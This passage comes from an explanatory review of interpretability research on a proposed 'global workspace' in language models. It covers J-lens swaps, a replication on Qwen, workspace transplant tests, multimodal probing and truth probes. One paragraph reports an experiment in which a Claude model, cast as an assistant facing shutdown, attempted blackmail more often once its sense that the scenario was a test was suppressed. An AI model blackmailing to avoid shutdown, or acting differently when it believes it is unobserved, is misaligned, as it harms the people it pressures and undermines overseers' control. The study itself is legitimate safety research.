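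Swapping intermediate concepts, such as "spider" for "ant", took effect about 17 percent earlier than swapping answers, such as "8" for "6". This suggests that the model first represents the animal and then uses it to find the number. If the vector for "ant" already contained some of the vector for "6", so that the swap inserted the answer directly, both swaps should start to work at the same depth. Similarly, when Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the J-lens ranking in that order.

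A workspace should also make the same state available for different purposes. The researchers tested this with prompts that asked for facts about France, such as its capital, language or continent, and made the same swap from "France" to "China" each time. They did the same for months, animals and number words, with 16 kinds of question in all. The new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials (40 percent), and in 101 (53 percent) when they doubled the strength of the swap.

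Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the J-lens before the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the workspace, or it may represent them in the workspace using directions that don't match the J-lens vectors for number words. A success rate of 40 percent is good evidence that some vectors can serve several purposes, but it leaves much of what the model does with these concepts unexplained.

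These experiments used questions that the models could usually answer, about facts they had learned in ordinary training. The results show something about how models combine facts successfully, but they don't explain why GPT-4o and the other models that Balesni and colleagues tested failed to combine two newly learned facts.

### Tasks that do not need the J-space

The researchers also gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in a language that the text never named, and swapped that language for another in the J-space while the model read the question. For a Spanish passage, they swapped "Spanish" for "French":

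| Task | Usual response | Response after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Give the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language (a French sentence interrupts it) | Yes | Yes |

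Over eight passages, answers to the first four kinds of question changed in nearly every trial, while the last two tasks were largely unaffected. The language's name appeared in the J-lens about equally often in all of these tasks. A researcher who read only the J-lens would find "Spanish" while the model continued the passage, and might wrongly conclude that this representation was keeping the text in Spanish.

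After the swap, the model names French as the passage's language and draws inferences from that, but continues the passage in Spanish. This makes it hard to say which language the model believes the passage is in. At least two states seem to represent the language, and the workspace state doesn't control everything the model does with that information.

Some information enters the J-space only when a task requires it. Models track the number of characters in a line so they can break it at the right place. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with line breaks, no numbers appeared in the J-lens, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties did not move the break. When asked for the length of a line, it answered 46 without the swap and 65 with it. When asked for the first letter of that number, it answered F without the swap and S with it.

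To see which abilities depend on the J-space, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position, across a range of layers. They kept the vectors for tokens the model was likely to output next, so that the removal would not simply block its answer. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-hop questions fell almost to zero. Predictions for ordinary text changed much less, and Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment, and finding answers in a passage. It did worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at summarising, translating, completing analogies and writing sonnets. Performance on mathematics problems fell less when the model could write out its working, presumably because it could then read intermediate results from the text.

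Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a division between flexible reasoning, which needs the J-space, and automatic processing, which does not, but the division is not entirely clear. For example, they list one-step recall of facts as automatic, yet removing the J-space greatly reduced scores on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The tasks the model could still do mostly let it choose an option or copy from a passage, whereas on the tasks it did worse on, it had to produce an answer, so the type of answer required may explain some of the difference. The researchers also suggest that we could define a task as automatic if it doesn't need the J-space. That would make the division true by definition, and they acknowledge that they cannot predict which tasks will need it.

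In another experiment, Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant that is about to be shut down and has found compromising information about the executive shutting it down. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-lens. When the researchers removed the vectors for these and related words, the model said the situation was a test in 3 percent of its responses, down from 71 percent. It attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 responses, compared with none before. A state representing the scenario as fictional therefore seems to have helped prevent blackmail. But Nanda points out that the intervention may just have stopped the model from writing words like "test" in its reasoning, which would affect what it wrote next.

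### Layers, capacity and broadcast

The J-lens gives readable output only in some layers. With layers numbered from 0 to 100 by depth, coherent words appear from about layer 38. From about layer 92, the readings mostly match the next token. Between these points, the top word often stays the same for several positions, which suggests a state that persists as the text continues. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also found the most synergy between attention heads in the middle layers, although they measured something quite different.

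The early layers may not be as empty as they look. The J-lens approximates everything between a layer and the output with one matrix, and this is probably least accurate when there are many layers in between. The researchers therefore looked for a change at layer 38 without using the J-lens. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by a country, and replaced the country's token vector with a mixture of the vectors for two countries, A and B:

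(1 − α) e_B + α e_A.

They raised α from 0 to 1 and measured how far the activation had moved from its value for B to its value for A. In early layers, it moved roughly in proportion to α. From about layer 38, it stayed near its value for one country and then switched sharply to its value for the other. This resembles ignition in the human brain. Dehaene and Naccache said in their first draft that the paper had not demonstrated ignition, but they describe this later experiment as showing a quick transition to an all-or-none state.

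A sharp boundary between words could arise simply because a model that has to identify a word must settle on one at some point, so it doesn't show that the words were competing for a place in a workspace. It also doesn't mean that the model discards uncertainty about everything. Barua and colleagues found that evidence from a passage and an image adds up smoothly in a model's answers. A model could settle quickly on which country a garbled word refers to and still give weight to several sources when answering a question about that country.

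The capacity of the J-space depends on how we measure it. The J-space accounts for less than 10 percent of the variance in activations at any layer. About 25 J-lens vectors are typically more active than we would expect by chance, but several may represent parts of one idea. To count ideas more directly, the researchers had the model read lists of 80 words and checked which words ranked in the top 25 at each comma. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read were present across the whole workspace band, and one or two in any single layer. When the words all belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 appeared after the model had read only the first few, so it was probably representing the category rather than remembering 80 items. Once the list switched to another category, the old words disappeared within a few items.

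The weights also provide evidence that many parts of the model can use J-space vectors. In the middle layers, the next MLP responds up to about ten times as strongly to a J-lens vector as to a random vector of the same length. Some attention heads copy J-lens vectors to later positions more strongly and accurately than they copy other vectors. Disabling the top 1 percent of these heads changed the model's next token at only 5 percent of positions, compared with 2 percent for random heads. But it had a large effect on a test in which researchers add a concept such as lightning to the activations, tell the model that someone may have inserted a thought, and ask whether it detects one. The model named the concept 54 percent of the time normally and 9 percent of the time with the heads disabled.

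### Is it a workspace?

Writing for Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies possible consciousness in AI systems, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long distinguish three claims in their contribution to the commentary. The weakest is that a model can report some of its representations and reason flexibly with them. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms controlling what enters it and what it affects. The strongest is that this stream is a workspace of the kind described by global workspace theory. Such a workspace connects specialised modules, broadcasts to all of them, and uses its current contents to select what enters next.

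Butlin and colleagues consider the evidence strong for the weakest claim and suggestive for a unified stream. Representations useful for arithmetic and for creative writing, for example, might be available for reasoning through separate mechanisms and have little influence on each other. The J-lens would find both, because both affect later words. It selects vectors with large effects on the output, so their influence on many parts of the model is also less surprising. The attention heads that copy J-space vectors could be a shared mechanism, but the published scores are averages, and each head may carry only part of the J-space. The researchers also haven't found what causes a concept to enter the J-space.

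The main gap in the case for the strongest claim is that Gurnee and colleagues don't show that Claude has the isolated modules that Baars's theory assumes, and all the layers of a transformer read the same residual stream anyway. Without isolated modules, it's unclear what broadcasting would mean. Butlin and colleagues reply that isolated modules may be an idealisation even for people, and they do not object to calling the J-space a workspace. The weaker claims probably matter more for combining beliefs, because a model could bring two facts together in a common format without having any modules.

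Another objection is that a transformer has no recurrent loops while it processes a token. The brain keeps a thought active through such loops, in which later areas send signals back to earlier ones. Gurnee and colleagues reply that a stack of layers can perform the same computation as a loop that runs a fixed number of times, and the order of 21, 42 and 49 in the arithmetic example fits this. After the last layer, though, the model can continue a line of reasoning only by writing a token and reading it back, or by attending to what it computed at earlier positions. Dehaene and Naccache regard this lack of self-sustaining activity as a key difference from the brain.

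Attention also lets a model retrieve earlier activations exactly, however long ago it computed them, whereas people's working memory degrades within seconds. The limit of about six unrelated words therefore applies to the J-space at one position, and is little guide to how many words the model could recall if asked. Gurnee and colleagues compare this retrieval to activity-silent memory in people, where an item can leave the active state and return when cued. The comparison is reasonable, but it weakens the analogy with a bottleneck, because a model has less need to select what to keep.

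The most serious problem for a theory of combined beliefs is that the J-lens gives an unordered list of concepts. If it produced "tower", "bridge", "cathedral" and "east" after a model had received the three facts about the invented tower, the model might have represented the tower as east of the cathedral, represented the cathedral as east of the tower, or connected nothing. Gurnee and colleagues recognise this limitation and suggest that the model may add structure, such as roles and relations, that the lens cannot detect. Butlin and colleagues similarly suggest that the real workspace might represent a dog differently depending on whether it is acting or being acted on. Nobody has shown this for the J-space, so the evidence supports a common store of concepts better than a common store of beliefs.

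The J-lens also misses concepts that have no single token. For example, it shows "prompt injection" as two separate words. This makes it hard to tell whether the workspace itself consists of words or only looks that way through the lens.

Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether any of this involves subjective experience. Butlin and colleagues think it modestly raises the probability of subjective experience, but they remain highly uncertain.

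### A replication on an open model

Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights. They used 25 prompts to calculate the Jacobian because Anthropic's tests suggested that 10 work nearly as well as 1,000.

The replication on Qwen had mixed results. Swaps had a weak but positive effect on verbal report, and telling the model to think of a concept worked moderately well. The middle layers formed two or three overlapping bands instead of one clear block. Tests with several languages and with misspelled words replicated, but those on arithmetic and on planning rhymes in poetry did not. Nanda says this could be due to mistakes in the replication or to Qwen being a weaker model.

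On two-hop questions in Qwen, swapping the final answer was consistently more effective than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda thinks the questions may have been too easy. To name the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model need not first identify France and then look up its capital. The word "champagne" could activate a general direction for French things, while the question activates a direction for capital cities, and the sum of the two might point to Paris. Swapping "France" for another country would then change the answer even though the model had not reasoned from one fact to the other. In the Claude experiments, the intermediate swap took effect earlier than the answer swap, which is evidence against this explanation.

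Nanda nevertheless thinks there is overwhelming evidence that models have what he calls a *cognitive space* for intermediate results. He also gives a theoretical reason to expect one. If many parts of a model produce and use the concept of basketball, it is efficient for them all to use the same direction for it, but a concept that one part passes to only one other could have a format private to those two. He offers no strong opinion on whether the cognitive space is a global workspace.

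The replication also shows how much the J-lens depends on a model's vocabulary. Qwen has single tokens for some Chinese phrases. One of these, 什么意思 ("what meaning"), appeared in the J-lens when the model read puns, crossword clues and other ambiguous text. Steering against it and three similar phrases made the model less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme. Nanda calls these results preliminary. If they are right, a workspace can contain something like a decision to interpret a sentence, and the J-lens would miss that decision in a model without a suitable token.

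### Relaying an answer or working it out

*Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) proposes a test for whether a network combines the information in its workspace with other information. Suppose one part of a network stores the fact that Jeff is holding a football, and another stores the fact that Jeff is in the room. The network correctly answers that the football is in the room, and fails if we cut the connection between the two parts. This could be what He and Wu call *recombination*, where the first part sends "Jeff" and the second looks up Jeff's location in its own memory. It could also be *relay*, where the first part stores the location as well and sends "room", which the second merely repeats. Neither measuring accuracy nor cutting the connection distinguishes the two.

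They solve this by taking a message from a run on a different input, called the donor, and inserting it into the original run. The inputs are chosen so that each possibility predicts a different answer. The original input puts Jeff in the room with the football and Bill in the hospital. The donor gives the football to Bill instead and puts him in the kitchen. A network that ignores the message will still answer "room". One that relays will answer "kitchen", which is correct for the donor. One that recombines will receive "Bill", look up Bill's location in the original input, and answer "hospital". He and Wu call this the *hybrid* answer, since it is wrong for both inputs and follows only from combining a fact from each.

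To run the test under controlled conditions, the researchers trained small language models, called AFGW, with 6.9 million parameters. Each has four modules. One reads only who holds what, another reads only where people are, and two read nothing. Modules can communicate only by competing to put messages into a workspace, which then broadcasts a weighted mixture to all of them. The part of the model that produces words cannot read the workspace directly. The researchers trained the models only on the correct answers and did not specify what the messages should contain.

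The four main models correctly answered 98 percent of questions that required both kinds of fact. Switching off the workspace lowered accuracy on these questions by 69 to 78 percentage points, but by at most 2.3 points on questions about a single fact. After the transplant, the models gave the hybrid answer in 97 percent of 2,048 cases and the donor's answer in 1 percent. Without the transplant, they gave the hybrid answer in 0.4 percent.

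He and Wu also found that the message worked by changing which record the receiving module looked up. The module searches its memory with a query, a vector that determines which record it retrieves. When they left the transplanted message in place but restored the module's original queries, the original answer returned in all but one of the 2,048 cases. When they inserted only the queries that the transplant had produced, the output matched that of the full transplant in all but one case. In a variant with three receiving modules, which stored people's locations, colours and access rights, a single message made all three produce their own hybrid answers in 84 percent of cases.

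The test would be worth little if it always found recombination. As a control, He and Wu built four small networks whose design forced them either to relay or to recombine, and the test identified the right process in every one of 4,096 cases. They then applied it to other workspace models, with different results:

| Trained model | With the workspace off | After the transplant | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
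| Main AFGW models | 69 to 78 points less accurate on two-fact questions | Hybrid answer in 97% of cases | Recombines |
| AFGW variant whose receiving module had random records in training | Fails | Donor's answer in 511 of 512 cases | Relays |
| The same variant with accurate records in training | Fails | Hybrid answer in all 512 cases | Recombines |
| Model in which one module reads every record | 2,017 of 2,048 answers still correct | No answer changes | Ignores the workspace |

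The two variants differed only in their training data. Both answered nearly every question, failed without the workspace, and gave identical results on an ordinary transplant, in which the donor's answer and the hybrid answer are the same. Only the three-answer test distinguished them. The last model had a broadcast but barely used it, because the module that read all the records could connect them by itself. A model can therefore have a workspace without using it to combine information.

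A workspace can also matter when removing it has little effect. Two models with a second connection between the modules lost only 22 and 6 answers out of 512 when the workspace was switched off, but the transplant still produced 76 and 134 new hybrid answers. In large models, information can usually take several routes, so removing one may reveal very little.

He and Wu have not tested the J-space, though they say the natural next target is the representations that Gurnee and colleagues found. Their only test on a pretrained model used Qwen2.5-1.5B, which wrote down a name and later looked it up in a table of codes. Transplanting the representation of the name raised the number of hybrid answers from 12 to 71 out of 128. This shows that the method can work on an ordinary transformer, but in this test the researchers already knew where the information was, and the model had written the name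 in its output.

The spider experiment, like an ordinary transplant, can't distinguish relay from recombination, because both predict the same answer. The model would answer 6 whether the vector for "ant" carries the number 6 or the model looks up how many legs an ant has. Researchers could separate the two with a prompt that says ants in a certain story have ten legs, then asks how many legs the animal that spins webs would have in that story. They would swap the "spider" vector for the "ant" vector only in the question, to leave the statement about ants unchanged. An answer of 8 would mean that the swap had no effect. An answer of 6 could come from a number carried by the vector or from the model's stored belief about ants, but an answer of 10 would show that a concept in the J-space can direct the model to a fact in the prompt.

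## Is the workspace amodal, or does the model think in words?

The vectors for "spider" and "ant" can redirect a model's reasoning, but each corresponds to an English word. The workspace may consist of something like words. Or it may hold concepts in an amodal format, and the J-lens may show them as words only because it can't output anything else.

### Words for a protein, a bug and a face

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al.) gives examples in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads something other than ordinary prose and the J-lens shows words that describe it. When the model reads a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, the words name the protein's biological function. When it reads code with a bug that nobody has pointed out, the words include "ERROR". When it reads a face drawn with typed characters, the J-lens shows words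 for a face. All three inputs reached the model as text tokens, so they are evidence about different kinds of text rather than about vision.

These words aren't just predictions of the next token. The tuned lens, which tends to give the model's eventual output, produced the next letter of the protein sequence and blank space for the face. Still, the model could be translating each input into words, or forming an amodal state that the readout labels with words. The readouts alone don't show that the model uses the words. Swapping "Spanish" for "French", for instance, did not stop it from continuing a passage in Spanish.

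### An English word behind a Chinese answer

In one experiment, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5, in Chinese, for the opposite of 小 (small), and it answered 大 (big). In the middle layers, the J-lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer. When the researchers swapped the English words for "long" and "longer", the model's answer changed to 长 (long).

The later layers turned a change in English-word vectors into a different Chinese word. The J-lens also showed the word "Chinese". Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model in some sense "thinks in English" and separately represents which language to translate into.

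The result fits an amodal format equally well. Like the logit lens, the J-lens would probably label even an amodal representation of largeness with an English word, because the text it averages over is presumably mostly English. Swapping that representation would change the Chinese answer too.

Some readouts mix languages even when the input is English. When Claude Opus 4.5 read fabricated English search results, the J-lens listed "fake", "injection" and the Chinese character for "fake". This suggests that vectors for translations point in similar directions, so one state can make both words more likely. Such a state is hard to describe as an English word, although it could still be verbal in a broader sense.

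### What the method imposes

Under the heading "Thinking in words", Gurnee and colleagues describe the workspace as organised mainly around representations that the model can put into words, whereas people's conscious thoughts also include images. They suggest two possible reasons. A language model can act only by producing tokens, so a format close to the vocabulary is convenient for later layers. Its inputs are also mostly words, so it needs to translate between perception and action less than people do. Gurnee and colleagues accept that the real workspace may include more than the J-space.

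The J-space looks verbal partly because the method ties every J-lens vector to a token. For example, "light" has only one vector, so the lens would show the same word for something that weighs little and for a bright room, even if the model kept the two ideas entirely separate.

But the method may leave out directions that matter for reasoning. To represent an unstated intermediate concept such as China, the researchers averaged activations over prompts that implied it in different ways, then subtracted the average for other intermediate concepts. J-lens vectors accounted for only 10 to 15 percent of the variance in the result. Swapping the J-lens part changed the answer as predicted in 61 percent of 90 two-hop prompts. Swapping the rest did so in 28 percent, but in only 6 percent when the J-space amounts stayed at their original values.

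So the directions that matter most for these inferences are close to word vectors but may not be word vectors themselves. Gurnee and colleagues looked for other candidates using a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a network that learns to express each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In the early workspace layers, the MLPs responded even more strongly to the SAE features most closely aligned with the J-space than to J-lens vectors. The researchers think these features may be closer to the true workspace directions because they don't have to match a single token. This favours the view that words are approximate labels, though the measure isolates each direction from the rest of the activation.

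### Inner speech or an amodal store

Anthropic's research summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the J-space to the way some people "think in words" without saying them aloud. According to Carruthers, inner speech is one way an amodal concept can enter working memory. The person prepares a sentence and imagines its sound without saying it.

The J-space resembles the preparation, since it contains words the model is disposed to output but may never produce. It has no obvious equivalent of hearing the sentence. It is also less sequential than speech. When Sonnet 4.5 had to think about citrus fruits and farm animals while copying a sentence, words for both often appeared at the same token, about as often as they would if neither affected the other. But a concept and a mental calculation rarely appeared together, so the J-space isn't always this parallel.

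The comparison with inner speech is therefore loose, but it leads to different predictions than the amodal view does. Gurnee and colleagues predict that a model able to generate images could develop a visual part of its workspace. The other predictions below are inferences from the two views.

| | Amodal store that the lens labels with words | Something like inner speech |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts with no single-token name | Each can have its own direction, and a longer name makes no difference | The model represents the name in parts, or relies on a description |
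| Spatial content | A layout can enter even if no short phrase describes it | Only what words can express enters, such as "left" or "east" |
| Models that generate images | The same states can guide both words and pictures | Visual states develop alongside verbal ones, because the model can also act by drawing |

### Concepts with longer names

To find vectors for words of more than one token, Gurnee and colleagues developed the *template lens*. They took about 12,700 common words and had Claude write passages that led up to each word without using it. They then averaged the model's activations at the end of these passages. If μ_w is the average for word w, and μ is the average over all words, the template is

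t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ).

Here Σ describes how activations vary across the passages, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. The template is the direction that best separates contexts where the model is about to output w from other contexts.

On 126 reasoning prompts, the J-lens became much worse at finding the intermediate concept as the concept's name grew from one token to four, while the template lens worked about equally well at every length. Swaps showed the same pattern. When asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model answered "Russian", but swapping the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the answer to "German". Swapping the J-lens vectors for the names' first tokens, "tch" and "beeth", could not produce this change.

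This is good evidence that the workspace does not consist of tokens. It is weaker evidence against inner speech, because people don't say "Tchaikovsky" to themselves in the pieces a tokenizer uses. The template lens also detects states in which the model is about to output a word, so it is biased toward verbal content. A harder test would be to teach a model a category from examples, without naming it, and then try to swap that category for another during reasoning.

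Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, propose another extension, called Concept Lens. It generates candidate phrases from likely first tokens and the prompt, has the model derive a representation of each phrase, and compares these representations with the original activation. On 2,400 multi-step questions and five models, it ranked the right concept in the top ten 36.6 percent of the time when it started from the J-lens and 54.5 percent when it started from the R-lens, compared with 21.7 percent for the template lens. Swapping the derived representations also shifted answers towards those that matched the new concepts. However, because the prompt helps generate the candidates, the method may favour concepts that a reader could have guessed from the prompt.

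Gurnee and colleagues' *oracle lens* goes further by describing an activation in free-form phrases. They trained a model to propose phrases and rewarded it when the sum of the phrases' vectors came close to the activation. For code that removes entries from a dictionary while looping over it, the phrases included "delete keys while iterating". That phrase is more informative than a list containing "delete" and "keys" because it expresses how they are related.

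At the ends of sentences and messages, the phrases often read like comments on the situation rather than predictions of the text. They may be the closest thing to inner speech in these results. But a language model wrote the phrases, and their grammar may have come from that model rather than from the activation. Researchers could check this using the invented tower by testing whether "the tower is east of the cathedral" fits the activation better than "the cathedral is east of the tower".

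### Pictures and positions

Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, adapted the J-lens to models that take images as well as text. They made one lens for the language model and another for the visual encoder. Both lenses measure effects on text, so they describe even the encoder's states in words.

In their first experiment, they asked Qwen3-VL-8B 100 questions about pictures and read its state just before it answered. The model had a picture that supported the answer, a sentence that stated it, both, or neither. The picture and the sentence each made the correct word more prominent in the lens, and both together did so about as much as the sentence alone. Content from pictures can therefore reach the same word directions as content from text. But the model was about to give that word as its answer, so we would expect some similarity at that point whatever the earlier format.

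An experiment with national flags gives more evidence about format. The researchers showed the model one country's flag, asked for the capital, and replaced part of its activation with the corresponding part from a run with another country's flag. When they replaced the part along vectors for the countries' names, including variant spellings and translations, the model named the other country's capital less than half the time. They then chose the five vectors for each country that best reconstructed the activation, excluding words for the capitals. Replacing the part along these vectors made the model name the other capital nearly every time. For Canada, a larger set chosen this way included "maple".

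The model's working representation of a country thus seems to contain more than the country's names. This favours a store of concepts over a store of words, although better-fitting vectors also copy more of whatever else the activation contains. In Claude, swapping single name vectors redirected 42 of 48 answers about countries, but those prompts contained the country's name. Huang and Wang expect a concept to be spread over more tokens when it comes from an image, because no word in the input anchors it. If so, the format still depends partly on the source. Repeating the experiment on the same model with the word "Canada" instead of the flag would help test this.

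The activations at the image positions also carry a trace of their source. The lens initially gave words such as "photo" and "image" for almost every picture, and the researchers usually had to subtract the average activation for other photographs to find the name of the object. We would expect a large shared component like this from the modality gap. The state just before the answer did not need this correction, so the format may depend less on the source as information moves from the image to the end of the prompt.

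Another experiment joined a visual encoder to a language model and trained only the connection between them. Names of objects became readable early in this training, although the language model's weights never changed. Pictures can therefore enter a format that a model learned from text alone. That format could be verbal, or it could be an amodal format that can be learned from text.

The evidence on spatial content is less decisive. The encoder lens gave "banana" and "yellow" in the right places when applied to individual patches of a kitchen scene. When the model was shown a blue cup to the left of a yellow book and asked about the object on the left, "cup" became more prominent than "book" in the workspace layers. "Blue" also tended to become more prominent, although the question didn't ask about colour. The model clearly used location to select an object, but the location could have remained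 in the arrangement of the patches while only the words entered the workspace. A better test would be to ask the model whether a dot lies inside an irregular outline that has no short description. If disrupting the J-space had no effect on the answer, the model would be using spatial information from outside it.

### From word vectors to images

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, moved J-lens vectors between models. They fitted a rotation that aligned two models' vectors for some words, then applied it to the vectors for other words. In one example, they took the difference between the vectors for "elephant" and "dog" in Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model, rotated it, and added it to the image patches of Qwen3-VL-2B. Qwen answered "elephant" when shown a photograph of a dog. The change affected only the region of the image where they had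 added the vector.

The method also worked with image classifiers that had never processed text. A rotated word vector raised the score for the matching class above almost all others, and vectors from the classifiers could also steer language models. The relations between J-lens vectors therefore aren't specific to language, although people chose and named the classes. But each pair of models needed its own rotation, so the models did not share a format, even though their vectors were related to one another in similar ways.

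Murphy and Brostow also used rotated vectors to change what SDXL, an image generator, drew. They added the vectors to SDXL's representation of the text prompt, so this doesn't test whether an image-generating model has a visual workspace. SDXL also doesn't write text. A more direct test would use a model that both writes and draws, find the directions that affect its drawings, and see whether changing them alters its reasoning on questions with verbal answers.

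### The other 93 percent

About 93 percent of the variance in Gurnee and colleagues' concept vectors lay outside the J-space. If this remainder contains amodal thoughts that the model can't easily put into words, the J-lens misses much of the model's thinking. It misses less if the remainder is mostly perceptual detail, or bookkeeping such as a word's position in a sentence.

The researchers applied the J-lens to each SAE feature and measured the *kurtosis* of its scores, or how sharply they concentrated on a few tokens. One feature with very high kurtosis (20.9) responded to phrases such as "strictly positive" and "restricted by a half-plane", and its top tokens were forms of "limit" in more than one language. Most features had low kurtosis, and these mainly tracked syntax and other surface details, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation (0.5) and the variable in a loop that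 counts down (0.3).

This suggests that much of what lies outside the J-space is bookkeeping, but it doesn't show what is in the 93 percent. Subtracting the average for other concepts should have cancelled any bookkeeping common to all concepts, so what remains is more likely to be specific to the concept. An SAE may also merge representations that the model keeps separate, and counting features doesn't show how much of the variance each explains.

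Another experiment points to something like perceptual detail. The researchers showed the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine the code was Python. "Python" became much more prominent in the J-lens, but the output of a probe for Python code, with its J-space component removed, hardly changed. Real Python code did change the probe's output. They found the same difference for verb tense, parts of speech and capital letters. The instruction seems to have put a label in the workspace without changing how the rest of the activation represented the text. Past-tense sentences could also strongly affect the tense probe while "past" ranked low in the J-lens.

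Amodal content that guides reasoning could still lie outside the J-space. The two-hop experiment gives some evidence against this, because swapping what lay outside the J-space had little effect when the J-space amounts were held fixed. But holding them fixed also kept the original concept in place, where it could compete with the new one.

The flag experiments suggest that Qwen3-VL-8B has a second representation of countries. The researchers showed the model a plain grey image and inserted the part of the activation that lay along 35 vectors for the correct country. The model then named the right capital about 85 percent of the time. When they instead showed it the real flag and replaced the same part with values from the grey image, it usually still answered correctly, so other directions must have carried enough information to find the capital. Those directions could represent the country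 amodally or preserve the flag's appearance. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities because every country appears as a flag.

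## What does a successful probe show?

The J-lens can show which concepts an activation contains, but not whether the model takes a statement about them to be true. It might show "Paris" and "France" for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France." To find something closer to a belief, researchers usually train a probe on true and false statements. But a probe can score highly by measuring something other than truth, or by using information that the model doesn't use.

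### Training and testing a linear probe

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained their probes in a typical way:

1. Collect statements with known truth values. One of their sets has 1,594 statements about where cities are, half of them true.
2. Give the model one statement at a time and record the activation h at a chosen layer and token. Researchers usually choose the final token, because only that position has access to the whole statement.
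3. Use some of the statements to find weights w, one for each number in h, and a constant b, so that y = σ(w · h + b) is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the sigmoid function, turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
4. Test the probe on the remaining statements.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, (1.5, 1), and the probe had w = (2, −1) and b = 0. Then w · h would be 2 and y would be about 0.88, so the probe would classify the statement as true. Poulis and colleagues first subtract the average activation, which lets them leave out b. The vector w has as many entries as the activation, so it is also a direction in activation space, and researchers often call it a *truth direction*.

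The test in step 4 is essential because a linear probe with more weights than training examples can fit almost any set of labels perfectly, even random ones. The city probe has a weight for each of the 4,096 numbers in the main model's activations, but only 1,116 training statements. A stricter test uses topics that did not appear in training, since a probe may rely on something peculiar to sentences about cities.

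Many of the results below are AUROC scores, which give the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and ranking every true statement below every false one gives 0.

### Three truth probes

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on Meta's OPT-6.7b using 6,084 statements about six topics, including animals, companies and chemical elements. They trained the probes on five topics and tested them on the sixth, where they were fairly accurate. The probes were small four-layer neural networks, which can learn more complicated rules than linear probes.

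Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark (2023) used a simpler method, the *difference of means*. It sets w to the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones.

*Contrast-consistent search* (CCS), which Collin Burns and colleagues proposed in 2022, needs no labels. It uses pairs consisting of a statement x⁺ and its denial x⁻, and adjusts the probe to minimise the average over all pairs of

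L = (1 − y(x⁺) − y(x⁻))² + min{y(x⁺), y(x⁻)}².

The first term is zero if the two outputs add up to 1, as the probabilities of a claim and its denial should. The second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 have a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 have a loss of 0.0001. CCS therefore pushes its outputs to the extremes however confident the model is, so they can't be read as the model's degrees of confidence. The loss also stays the same if the two outputs in every pair are swapped, so researchers have to decide afterwards which end means "true".

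Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) report in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that CCS was often more than 80 percent accurate in the original experiments, and slightly more accurate than the models' own answers. This suggested that a model could represent a statement as true while giving a false answer. But CCS was only 62 percent accurate on GPT-J, the one model in those experiments with the decoder-only design that most chatbots now use.

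### Truth and negation

Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p (the *polarity*) be +1 for an affirmed statement and −1 for a negated one. Their product, a = t × p, is +1 if the city and country in the statement belong together, whether the statement affirms or denies that they do.

| Statement | t | p | a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | +1 | −1 |
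| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 | −1 |

A probe that reads a would classify every affirmed statement correctly and every negated one incorrectly. If the training and test statements are all affirmed, t and a are identical, so no amount of such data can show whether the probe reads t or a.

CCS avoids this mistake because a is the same for a statement and its denial. But p changes along with t, so a probe that detects only the word "not" can have almost no loss. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtract the average activation for affirmed statements from the activation for each affirmed statement, and do the same for negated statements.

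The example also shows that a more flexible probe could compute the truth itself instead of reading it from the activation. Since t = a × p, an activation could contain a and p in separate directions without containing t in any single direction. A linear probe could not then recover t, but a small neural network could by learning to multiply a by p. Similarly, a flexible probe might connect the facts about the invented tower, the bridge and the cathedral even if the model had only stored them separately.

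### Probes that failed on denials

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes for LLaMA 30b, a Meta model with 60 layers, and wrote negated versions of the statements about science and companies. They reported the accuracy of the best of ten probes in each case, so the figures are probably somewhat too high.

| Topic and layer | Affirmed | Negated | Negated, after training on denials about the other topic |
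|---|---|---|---|
| Science, layer 60 | 83% | 41% | 53% |
| Science, layer 56 | 82% | 37% | 57% |
| Science, layer 52 | 81% | 37% | 60% |
| Companies, layer 60 | 72% | 56% | 57% |
| Companies, layer 56 | 77% | 46% | 63% |
| Companies, layer 52 | 74% | 43% | 60% |

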